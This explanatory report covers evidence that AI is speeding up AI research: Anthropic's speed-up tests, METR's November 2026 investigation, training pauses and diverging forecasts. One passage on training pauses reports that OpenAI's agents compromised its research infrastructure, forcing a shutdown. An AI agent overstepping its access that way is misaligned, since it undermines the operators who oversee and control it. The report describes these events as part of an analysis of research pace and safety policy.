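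Anthropic's own tests also show that Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. The company measures how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting program left a lot of room for improvement, so these figures don't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

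In a less restricted test, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. They designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

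Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a good next step in research. It took 129 moments from real work when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier.

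That comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when people had made poor decisions. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers met both kinds of situation equally often, the models would win about 42 per cent of the comparisons. The improvement over five months is therefore better evidence than the 64 per cent figure.

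Computing power may be another limit. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025. But its computing power had also grown a lot, so it's unclear how many of the extra experiments were due to AI. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In a November 2026 report, METR examined how fast the models themselves were improving. It used the benchmark scores behind the 1.9-fold growth of Anthropic's index, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on agents, and about 15 interviews. The evidence included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

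From all this, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

METR concluded that AI was likely responsible for most of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Staff reports of large gains from AI also fit a doubling of the pace. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers, but METR saw some signs that work done fully by AI would soon play a larger role.

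Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the public version and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

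The investigation is still the best evidence, because METR is independent of Anthropic and measured the models' improvement instead of the amount of code. Its attribution of the faster pace to AI is less certain, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have progressed since October 2025 without its own models. More staff or one unusually good idea could also have raised the pace.

### Has research doubled in speed because of AI?

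Only two months earlier, in September 2026, Anthropic had been more cautious. It reported in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI. According to Zvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out that month.

METR's findings are compatible with this, because progress at Anthropic can be twice as fast as before without AI alone having doubled it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, AI alone has made progress between 1.5 and 2 times as fast.

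The distinction also affects safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take when its models reach certain thresholds, one of which concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company seems to have crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands under the policy.

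Amodei had gone further than his company's system card in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, where he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI supports him if he means that AI contributes to the development of its successors, but no published evidence shows that AI systems design and build their successors by themselves. Anthropic uses the term in the second sense and wrote a few months before the essay that the company was "not there yet".

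Faster research also does not necessarily lead to continuing acceleration. The returns to research would have to be high enough for the speed-up to keep growing. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback from better AI to faster research "not currently strong enough".

METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk that the acceleration will continue. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

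The growth estimates don't settle the question either. An earlier system card estimated that Anthropic's index had recently grown at about 1.7 times its old rate, and METR's figure is 1.9. The increase could mean the speed-up is growing, but the estimate also rose because METR included more internal models, and its uncertainty interval includes both figures. Epoch AI's index, which covers the whole industry, was still rising at the same steady rate in September.

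### How training pauses affect the trend

Several companies slowed their own research in 2026, which makes the trend harder to interpret. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training because its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with strict new limits. It also responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

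Such pauses can hide progress from anyone who sees only public models. On Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, a two-month delay leaves the record about 2.3 points lower than it would have been. When the delayed model comes out, the record jumps, and progress seems to accelerate even if research has gone at a constant speed. Release delays distort data from internal models less, which is one reason METR's investigation is valuable.

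Pausing work on one model may not slow a company's research much, because researchers can use the computing power for something else. OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in the workloads OpenAI analysed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. Some of the work on other models was probably less valuable than the training it replaced.

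Restrictions tightened in late September, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and, according to Reuters, shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If companies do so, slower growth in 2027 would not show that AI had failed to speed up research, because they might have slowed down in response to that speedup.

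### Why forecasts differ by decades

The successes of early 2026 made some forecasters expect automation much sooner. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubled its author's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15 per cent to just under 30. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.)

The main reason was that AI had become surprisingly good at one kind of programming task. These tasks, such as writing a replacement for an existing program, are easy to check and need no new ideas. An agent can write its own tests, run them and keep correcting its mistakes. The author estimated that the 50 per cent time horizon on such tasks in March 2026 was between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be only four times as long.

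He thinks the time horizon on these tasks is already growing superexponentially. An agent that reliably detects and fixes its own mistakes can in principle keep working indefinitely, so each doubling eventually becomes easier than the last. This is the clearest proposed case of superexponential progress in a real skill, but the evidence is mostly a few large demonstrations and his own trials.

In those trials, agents completed the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. They did much worse on an AI research task where earlier researchers had already found the easy improvements. There they made about as much progress as humans would in a few days to a little over a week, because they struggled to find good ideas and to decide which ones deserved more time.

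The post therefore forecasts only a moderate speed-up in AI research from skill at easily checked tasks. Most experiments at AI companies either cost a lot to evaluate or require judgement to design and interpret, and AI judgement has been improving more slowly than other abilities. The post's author also expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years. His median date for "parity" in AI research is early 2031. A company reaches parity when it would lose less by dismissing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

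The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its forecasts on METR's time horizons. In April 2026, it estimated that these horizons double every four to four and a half months. Such forecasts assume that the trend will continue on harder tasks and that skill at measured tasks will carry over to real research. The predicted dates can shift by years if either assumption fails, or if AI begins to speed up its own development sooner than expected.

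In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts in April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey counts a system as generally intelligent only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. AI could take over AI research many years before it met that standard in law, teaching and management.

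The 2031 and 2050 forecasts differ by nearly two decades partly because they answer different questions. The rest of the gap reflects disagreement about how far and how quickly success in programming will extend to other work. The institute has noted that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But most benchmark tasks are ones a computer can check, and the slower forecasts rest on doubts about other kinds of work.
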